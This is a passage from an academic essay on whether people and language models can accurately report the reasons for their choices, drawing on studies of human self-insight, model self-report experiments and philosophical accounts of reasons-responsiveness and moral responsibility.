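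The low correlations are also imprecise, because each rests on only five details. With five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be unlikely by chance. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

### Comparing reported weights with decisions

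To check one person's reasons, a researcher needs many decisions by that person. In judgment analysis, the person rates a long series of cases that differ in a few known features. The researcher then uses regression to find the formula that best reproduces the ratings:

$$\hat{Y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted rating, each $x$ is the value of a feature, and each $b$ is the weight of that feature in the person's ratings. The features should vary independently. If the experienced candidates are also the educated ones, the regression can't separate the influence of experience from that of education. Finally, the person reports how much each feature mattered, and the researcher compares these reported weights with the regression weights.

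Suppose a member of a hiring panel has rated sixty candidates, with these results:

| Feature | Weight in her ratings | Weight she reports |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Education | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Confidence | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.35. She is right that experience matters most, but her report could still mislead someone about her next decision. If Tim is one point ahead of Arya on experience, Arya is two points ahead on education, and they are equally confident, the weights in her ratings favor Tim by 0.4 points, while the weights she reports favor Arya by 0.3.

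The regression also gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the formula captures. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) explain that $R^2$ measures how consistently the person uses the features, and that the rest of the variation measures inconsistency. But some of the rest may be consistent behavior that the formula can't express. For example, a panel member may value experience only up to five years. Doherty and colleagues also note that these formulas can be useful even if they don't resemble the person's thinking.

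Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that such a test compares the researcher's reconstruction of how a person decides, inferred from the decisions, with the person's own reconstruction. A mismatch could therefore come from an error in either. The panel member may know how she decides but struggle to express it in numbers, or she may report how much education matters in general instead of how much it mattered among these sixty candidates.

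Most of the early studies tested clinical psychologists diagnosing patients or stockbrokers assessing shares. According to Nisbett and Wilson, a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that these professionals had poor insight into how they weighted different factors. Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that almost all the studies had found at least some correspondence between stated and actual weights. They attributed it to professional training, since a stockbroker can recite the rules she learned without examining her own decisions. They recommended also asking her which weights she had learned to use, or which a typical stockbroker uses, and checking whether her report about herself predicts her decisions better than those answers do. Blandfort and Pawar's question about "capable AI agents in general" is a similar control for models.

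Researchers can also ask people to recognize their own weights, which avoids the difficulty of producing numbers. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British family doctors tried to pick out descriptions of their own prescribing from a set that included other doctors'. They were no better at recognizing the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had calculated from their decisions. Failing to recognize a calculated policy is therefore weak evidence of poor insight, because doctors may have similar trouble recognizing the policies they stated.

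In a second study, 30 doctors chose which information to look at before deciding on a prescription. When they reported how much each piece of information had influenced them, their answers reflected what they had chosen to look at, but not how they had used it in their decisions. The doctors may have known what they had paid attention to and assumed that it had influenced them. A panel member who spends a long time reading about education could make the same mistake.

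### Choosing homes and films

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue that older studies probably misjudged people's awareness by assuming that everyone weighs all the features and adds them up. Only 40% of their own participants did so. The others took shortcuts, such as choosing based on a single feature or noting which option was better on each feature but not by how much.

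American adults recruited online each made 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table described each pair by nine features, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers asked participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants rated how much each feature had mattered and said which of three shortcuts they had used. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature and which shortcuts they used.

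The correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It averaged 0.57 in a third study, where participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. About half of the participants in the home studies had used only one feature, which makes a perfect correlation easy to get. Without people who used only one feature, the three averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly reported whether they had used each of the three shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

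Morris and colleagues then showed each person's choices to an outsider and paid the outsider for working out the weights accurately. This is a stricter control than Nisbett and Wilson's, whose outsiders had only a general description. The average correlation was still lower for outsiders than for the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Outsiders who were demographically similar to the person did no better than others. Morris and colleagues think introspection plausibly explains the advantage, but acknowledge that people may also have drawn on memories of earlier choices, which the outsiders didn't have.

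The results would have surprised many decision scientists. When 147 of them predicted the average correlation for homes, their mean guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. But accuracy varied widely between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Participants' scores on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight did not predict how accurate they were, so a person's confidence in her self-knowledge is a poor reason to trust her account.

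The tables listed every feature that could matter, which probably made the task easier than explaining an ordinary choice. An employer's reaction to a candidate's appearance would not be on such a list. Results for other choices are mixed. Cash (2021) found surprisingly low correlations between reported and estimated weights in two studies of choosing a school. Measurement error may explain some of the difference between studies. A later version of the method (Cash, 2023) uses 14 choices instead of 100, which leaves more error in the estimated weights.

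Carlson (2023) studied motives, such as how much people cared about benefiting others. People's reports closely matched the preferences their choices revealed, and were more accurate than outsiders' inferences. When the researchers experimentally shifted people's preferences, the reports changed accordingly. This is closer to a counterfactual test, because a person who repeated a fixed description of herself would have given the same report after the shift.

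Morris and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had already made, and estimated the weights from those same choices. The study therefore shows that people can describe their past choices well, but not how well those descriptions predict later ones. Someone who chose by size and reported it correctly might choose by location next week. Testing this requires people to make new choices after they report their reasons, and reporting them may change those choices.

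### How giving reasons can change the choice

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993) with five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous pictures, mostly of cats and other animals. The participants were 43 women at the University of Virginia. Half of them, chosen at random, wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters and were then unexpectedly allowed to take one home. The experimenter left the room so that nobody would see which one they took.

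Twenty of the 21 women who had not analyzed the posters (95%) took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons (64%). An experimenter telephoned most of the women about 25 days later and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would accept for it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, by about half a standard deviation, although both groups had liked their chosen posters about equally at the start.

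Wilson and colleagues think that people name whichever features are easiest to put into words, even if those features had little to do with their first reaction. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, but nearly as many for disliking the paintings as for liking them. They then adopted the opinions their reasons implied. Weeks later, they had probably forgotten the reasons and returned to their usual taste.

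The last step is an inference, because nobody recorded what the women thought of the posters before they wrote about them. The study was also small. Only eight women in the group that gave reasons took a humorous poster, and the experimenter later reached six of them. The effect on ratings was clearer among women who had taken fewer art courses. Wilson and colleagues suggest that giving reasons is less likely to change people's opinions of something like a can opener, because its good and bad points are easy to describe.

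The women's stated reasons predicted their behavior fairly well at first. The opinions they expressed had an average correlation of 0.93 with their ratings a few minutes later and 0.58 with their choice of poster. Someone who read the reasons could therefore have made good predictions, but partly because writing them had changed the women's choices. The reasons would have been poor predictors of which poster a woman would have chosen without being asked to explain, or which one she would prefer a month later.

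A stated reason can thus predict later choices without describing what caused an earlier preference. Giving a reason may act as a commitment, as when people in the Swedish political study continued to favor answers they had argued for. Researchers can detect this effect by having a randomly chosen group make the same choices without giving reasons. With models, they can ask the next question in a new conversation.

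### The same method with models

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) applied the weights method to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024. Their study is the closest match to the human studies, and Adam Morris worked on both projects.

The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. They gave each character random weights for five features, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without stating the weights. When the models made new choices for the characters, the weights estimated from those choices correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences.

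In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature. The models could not see any of their choices. The table shows how closely the reports matched the weights the trained models used.

| Version of the model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
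| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The low correlations in the first row show that the models could not have produced the later reports from general knowledge about condos and shoppers, though such knowledge could have produced many of the explanations in the swap between model families. For the last row, the researchers trained each model on correct reports for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. This training also raised accuracy for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had not learned from examples, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. General knowledge could account for some of that accuracy, because the weights for these new characters were not random.

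Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have trained it to say that Macbeth prefers low ceilings, in which case it could say so without examining how it chooses.

They compare the trained models' scores with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people, and conclude that models can report their weights about as accurately. This overstates how well the models do relative to people, because the 0.80 is an average of separate correlations, one for each person, while the models' figures pool 500 weights from 100 characters. When Morris and colleagues pooled their participants' weights, the standardized regression coefficients, which are roughly comparable to correlations, were 0.65, 0.74 and 0.52. People reached these figures without training, while the models scored between 0.40 and 0.54 before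 they were trained on correct reports.

Other differences make it hard to say which group did better. People described their own preferences and could remember making the choices, while the models played characters and had no record of their choices in the conversation. People also had to report on nine features instead of five, though many had used only one when choosing. The researchers averaged the models' reports over ten prompts, which removes some random error.

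### A matched test for people and models

None of these studies used the same counterfactual simulatability test on people's and models' explanations of their own choices. Hong and Roth's human participants, for example, were observers who predicted a model's answers. In a matched test, people and models would choose between the same pairs of homes and explain each choice in their own words, within the same length limit. They would then choose between new pairs that differed from the originals in one or two features.

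Observers would predict these later choices with no explanation, with the chooser's explanation, and with one from someone else who made the same original choice, as in the swap between model families. The same group of people and models should judge all the explanations without knowing who wrote them, because they might trust one kind of writer more.

Memory is harder to match between people and models. A delay and filler choices would make people less likely to repeat themselves from memory. The researchers could also run the models a second time with their earlier choices and explanations still in the conversation. Some people and some models should also make all the choices without explaining them, to check whether giving reasons changes the later choices.

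The scores would also need a separate noise ceiling for each group, because people and models may differ in how consistently they choose. Suppose the test produced these results:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Observers' accuracy without explanations | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Observers' accuracy with explanations | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| NSG | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Share of the reachable improvement | 0.47 | 0.35 |

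The models' explanations have the higher NSG, but people's explanations produce a larger share of the possible improvement. A researcher who ignored how much improvement was possible would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which explanations were more informative.

The ceiling is harder to estimate for people than for models, because people can repeat a choice only a few times before they start to remember it. If people repeat their choice 68% of the time when they see a pair twice, their ceiling could be anywhere from 68% to 80%. It would be 80% if they had an 80% chance of making their usual choice on every pair, and 68% if they always made the same choice on some pairs and chose at random on the rest.

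## What consistency shows about responsiveness to reasons

A matched test could show whether people's or models' explanations help an observer more. It would not settle whether either group responds to reasons, because a speaker can describe her choices badly and still make them for good reasons.

Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, start from the idea that people control an action, in the sense that responsibility requires, when the mechanism that produces it, such as ordinary deliberation, is their own and responds to reasons. A seizure also produces movements, but no reason would change them.

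### Recognizing reasons and acting on them

Coates and Swenson (2012) explain in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* that the account has two requirements. The stricter one, receptivity, requires the agent to recognize reasons, including some moral ones, across many possible cases and in a pattern that makes sense to an outsider who knows her values and beliefs. Suppose Eric thinks that a price of $1,000 is a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but sees no such reason at $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000. He seems not to understand why the price matters.

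Reactivity, the more lenient requirement, is met if the person would act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible case. For example, Marcia has promised to collect a friend from the airport. She knows she should go, but she is depressed and stays on the couch. She would get up if her apartment were on fire or if leaving it would win her a million dollars. Her depressed deliberation can therefore still move her to act, and she is partly responsible for breaking her promise. Coates and Swenson argue that she is less to blame than Thomas, who skips the same trip to watch a favorite film, because her situation would have to change more drastically than his before she would go.

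The most direct way to test for this pattern is to change the case. A tester could give Arya one more year of experience than Tim, then two, five and ten, and record what the panel member says and whom she chooses. Her comments would suggest whether she recognizes Arya's growing advantage as a reason, and her choices would show whether she acts on it. She would be like Eric if she chose Arya with two extra years but not with five, and couldn't say why.

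Asking a person the same question again keeps the reasons the same, so it can't show how she responds to different ones. It tests only whether the same mechanism is at work, which matters because Fischer and Ravizza hold the mechanism fixed when they compare cases. If she deliberates carefully on Monday and follows her mood on Thursday, her choices on Thursday reveal little about her deliberation on Monday. Even the evidence about the mechanism is indirect, because different processes can produce the same stated reason, and a single process involving chance can produce several. If paraphrasing the question changes her choice, she is responding to something that isn't a reason, though she may respond to reasons as well.

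Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, considers it unclear how to identify the mechanism behind an AI system's action, or how to decide whether it is sensitive enough to reasons. For a language model, identifying the mechanism depends partly on what counts as the respondent. If the mechanism is the model's weights, every run uses the same one. If it includes the reasoning the model writes before it answers, a run that discusses experience may use a different mechanism from one that discusses education. A similar question arises with people, since Coates and Swenson hold fixed Marcia's depressed deliberation rather than her deliberation in general.

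Random sampling also makes the reactivity requirement too easy to meet. A program that picked candidates by tossing a coin would sometimes choose Arya when she was clearly better, without reacting to her merits. A system that involves chance should instead be tested on whether a reason changes how often it makes a choice. Suppose a model's score for "Tim" starts three points above its score for "Arya", and each year of experience added to Arya's CV closes the gap by one point. At temperature 1, the model chooses Tim in 95% of runs at first, then in 88%, 73%, 50% and 27% with each added year. The model responds to experience in an orderly way, even though its choices are evenly split when Arya has three added years.

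A person or model can also recognize a reason without acting on it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) studied healthcare decisions about patients who smoked, drank, took drugs or ate badly. Language models judged how responsible patients were for this behavior much as people did, but did not act on those judgments. The models may have failed to act on a reason they recognized, which would be a failure of reactivity, or they may disagree with people about what counts as a reason. Someone can consistently believe that a patient is responsible for smoking and that this should not affect her treatment.

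### Four combinations

A stated reason can be stable without predicting other choices, and vice versa. The table gives an example of each combination. In each example, a panel member or a model has chosen Tim over Arya.

| | Reason predicts related choices | Reason does not predict them |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable reason** | She always cites experience, and chooses Arya when Arya has more of it | She always cites experience, but still chooses Tim when Arya has more of it |
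| **Unstable reason** | She cites experience one day and language skills the next, and both affect her other choices | A model cites experience in one run and education in the next, but picks whichever candidate comes first |

Stated reasons are good evidence of responsiveness to reasons when they are stable and predict other choices, and poor evidence when they do neither. Reasons with only one of these properties are harder to judge.

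A panel member who always gives the same false reason would look consistent to a researcher who only repeated the question. Whether she responds to reasons depends on what drives her choices. If she prefers men whatever their experience, an outsider can understand the pattern in her choices, but the pattern is prejudice. If she chooses candidates for their language skills, which the job requires, she is responding to a good reason and is wrong only about which one. Her claim that she chooses by experience is false in both cases, so a false claim does not show that she is unresponsive to reasons. To find out, testers have to change the case, as they did with GPT-5.2's traffic dilemma.

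The false story still causes trouble. A colleague who believes it will argue with her about experience and fail to persuade her, because experience never influenced her.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* describes two experiments that compared how often models succeeded at a task with how often they explained it correctly. In one, models tried to improve the settings of a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Their changes often worked, but not for the reasons they gave, and their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanation. In the other, they adjusted the settings for training a machine-learning model, and their rate of correct explanation was 30 points higher than their success rate. The models were explaining how the settings worked rather than why they had chosen them, but the results show that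 a system can act well while giving a false explanation.

Suppose a model chooses Tim in every run but cites his experience in six runs and his education in four. Suppose it also reliably chooses the better-qualified candidate in hundreds of other cases. Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements don't include giving the same explanation each time, so the model's shifting reasons don't count against it.

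However, a feature the model never mentions could explain this consistent behavior. If better-qualified candidates also have longer CVs, a model that preferred long CVs would make the same choices. A tester could check this by padding the weaker candidate's CV with irrelevant details. If the model still chooses the better-qualified candidate, its two explanations may each give part of the reason. If it switches to the padded CV, neither explanation describes what decided the choice.

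### Do unstable reasons disqualify a model?

One argument that models do not respond to reasons is that an agent who chooses for a reason has a particular reason for each choice, while a model may give a different reason for the same choice in every run. On this argument, the model had no reason and only produced text that sounds like one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report a similar challenge to the idea that models have beliefs, based on how much their outputs change with the prompt. Keshet gives the example of a model that asserts in one context that people ought to keep promises, justifies breaking them in another, and cannot reconcile the two.

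This argument overlooks choices that have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose Tim has more experience than Arya and also speaks Dutch, and either advantage would be enough for the panel member to choose him. She can truthfully cite either one. But a test that removes one advantage at a time would make both explanations look false, because she would still choose Tim for the advantage he has left. She switches to Arya only when he loses both. To test each reason fairly, a tester needs pairs of candidates who differ only in that feature.

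The philosopher Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons provides another reply. On this view, a feature that is a reason for an act in one context may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. Tsu's *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness* uses the example of lying. The fact that a statement is a lie normally counts against making it, but in a bluffing game it may count in favor. Dancy calls the game an enabler, a condition that lets the feature count as a reason without being part of the reason.

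Keshet's model could therefore be right in both contexts, for instance if someone had used threats to get the second promise. Similarly, Tim's long experience might count in his favor for a job running a department and against him for a traineeship.

Holism explains why reasons may differ between contexts, but not why they would differ across ten runs of the same prompt, where the job and candidates are identical. It can also excuse too much, because whenever a stated reason fails to predict the next choice, the speaker could claim that an unmentioned enabler was missing. A tester can prevent this by asking, before presenting the next case, what would stop experience from counting.

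People would fail this standard too. Some former employees gave one reason for leaving in their exit interview and another later. Millière and Buckner note that people accept an invalid argument more readily when they find its conclusion believable, and that models have the same bias. We don't conclude from these failures that people can't reason. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (what a system can do) from performance (what it does on a given occasion), and a confusing question can lower performance without reducing competence.

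A model can therefore be inconsistent and still respond to reasons. Someone torn between two equally good candidates may pick either one and mention whichever advantage comes to mind, but she is still responding to reasons if she always rejects an unqualified third candidate. Inconsistency is more worrying if it does not decrease when the choice becomes easier. A model that switched candidates as often when Arya was far better as when she was slightly better would not be responding to the size of her advantage.

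### Does human confabulation excuse models?

People confabulate, and we still regard them as responsive to reasons, so perhaps confabulation shouldn't count against models either. This is a fair objection to disqualifying models for confabulating, but it doesn't show that they are responsive to reasons.

People's failures may occur mostly in close or trivial choices. In *Refining our Understanding of Choice Blindness*, Davies describes wanting a strawberry tart at one moment and cheesecake at another. Someone unexpectedly asked to explain such a slight preference can easily give a reason for liking the dessert as if it were a reason for preferring it. Davies points out that moral choices are different, since nobody thinks lying becomes acceptable because they want variety.

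However, people also fail on serious questions, not only on choices about desserts and strangers' faces. Shortly before a Swedish general election, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to rate moral and political statements, then secretly reversed two of the statements and asked them to explain their ratings. *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) reports that 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement. People missed 31% of the reversals even when they had given the most extreme rating possible. Some may have changed their minds, or noticed and said nothing. Still, the biased hiring and admissions decisions in Norton and colleagues' studies were serious too.

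A better rejoinder is that others can hold people to what they said. If the panel member cites experience on Monday, a colleague can remind her of that on Thursday, when Arya is the more experienced candidate. She then has to choose Arya, take back what she said, or explain what is different this time. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on an account associated with the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which commitments exist only within a practice of asking for reasons and assessing each other's answers. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad uses Brandom's standard to ask whether a model that explains itself is taking part in this practice or only producing text shaped like reasons.

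A user can challenge a model in the same way within a conversation. In a new conversation, the user has to supply the earlier reason, and the model may respond just as readily to one the user made up. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that responsibility for what a chatbot says seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots do not really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

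Even if people and models confabulated equally often, they might not have the same capacity. Two students can both score 60% on an arithmetic test, one because she is careless and the other because he has memorized some of the answers. A teacher could tell them apart by allowing more time, which will probably help only her, or by changing the questions, which will lower only his score. Researchers could similarly warn people and models that a record may be false and see which of them recover their original answers. In the experiment with altered ratings of faces, people recovered theirs fairly well after a warning.

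Equal success can mislead in the same way. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that testing whether models' moral judgments match people's may not adequately assess moral reasoning.

It also matters whether a bad explanation is a mistake or a malfunction. Keshet points out that a thermometer showing the wrong temperature is faulty, not mistaken. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) suggests that social scientists' methods for interpreting other cultures can help us decide when a model's strange behavior is irrational and when it needs a non-rational explanation. The panel member's confabulation is irrational because she can reason about candidates but failed to do so properly. To say the same about a model, we would first need evidence that it has this ability.

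### Stating a reason as a commitment

A stated reason can also influence what the speaker does next. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett describe the philosopher Richard Moran's view that a person who can give reasons for a choice is its author, and knows what she has chosen through her reasons for endorsing it. The philosopher McGeer likewise holds that people have authority about their own minds because they can shape them. When the panel member says that she values experience, she may be partly deciding to value it.

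Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, explains how this could work with an imaginary robot that narrates its own life. The robot tries to keep its story consistent with its behavior, either by reporting where it is going or by going where it said it would. Suppose it needs batteries from the supply closet and a book from the library. Saying "I'm on my way to the library" can lead it to choose the library, though it probably wouldn't if the robot had no other reason to go there. Velleman thinks people do the same when they say "I'm going home" at the end of the day to get themselves to leave. He also cites research suggesting that some people vote because they predicted they would.

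The panel member's explanation could therefore become true of her later choices. She was wrong about why she chose Tim, but because she cited experience, she may give it more weight next time.

Some evidence supports this, though the effect depends on the kind of choice. When people were shown a face they had rejected as if they had chosen it, those who defended it tended to choose it when they saw the pair again. But people who had listed reasons for the state of their romantic relationship then predicted its future less accurately than people who had not. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett suggest that giving reasons may establish a preference when people had none before and little personal investment in the matter. If so, stated reasons may have the least influence on the choices people care about most. However, arguing for a political answer they had not given may have strengthened people's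 support for it for at least a week.

It is unclear what could carry such a commitment from one fresh sample of a model to the next. The panel member remembers the reason she gave, wants to be consistent and has colleagues who heard her. Citing experience in one conversation doesn't make a model more likely to favor it in another, and if the two conversations agree, it is because the same parameters produced both. Developers could train the model on its earlier explanations, but then the developers would be enforcing the commitment. Otherwise, only text can carry it, such as saved notes, a standing instruction or an earlier answer that the user pastes in.

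*Making Up One's Self* (2002) argues that even a person's commitments guide her future conduct only if she renews them when the time comes to act. A model that found "I put experience first" in its notes could perhaps renew that commitment too, so text might be enough to carry a commitment forward.

A tester could tell renewal from copying by giving the model its own earlier reason in some conversations and an invented bad one in others, such as a preference for candidates with short names. The tester could also include a traineeship, for which long experience is not an advantage. A model that followed every reason it was given would only be copying. If it rejected the bad reason and followed its own except for the traineeship, it would be behaving much more like a person with a commitment. Even then, it might have rejected the invented reason because it was bad, not because it belonged to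 someone else, so the tester should also try an equally good invented reason.

### Philosophers on both sides

Keshet argues that models do not meet even the conditions set by compatibilists, who hold that free will is possible in a deterministic world. In his view, a responsible agent must evaluate reasons, recognize them as reasons and regard its actions as its own, while models only follow statistical correlations. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that it was initially trained to do so. A statistical process might still respond to reasons, as a process made of firing neurons does.

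Their warning does not address Keshet's requirement of ownership. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own. For Keshet, ownership depends on whether a system's states mean anything to the system itself, and no consistency test can establish that.

On the other side, *Moral Agency in Silico* follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in defining free will by what a system can do, so a deterministic system could have it. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity could act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality without being conscious. If this is right, a lack of consciousness would not rule models out as moral agents, but we would still need to show that they have these capacities. Cappelen and Dever, whom Millière and Buckner also discuss, go further. They argue that we are justified in saying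 that models answer questions, and therefore also in attributing to them the beliefs and intentions that answering involves.

Fleig-Goldstein holds that an AI system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms. Someone can follow a norm without being committed to it, and people who are committed to a norm still make mistakes in following it, accept criticism and try to do better. He proposes to identify commitments through a capacity he calls meta-reflection, which is the ability to change strategy to keep performing as well as possible when internal limits change.

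In the hiring case, a tester might halve the amount of reasoning a model could write before choosing a candidate. A model committed to hiring the most experienced person should then look at the job histories first, while one without that commitment might use all its reasoning on the cover letters and then guess.
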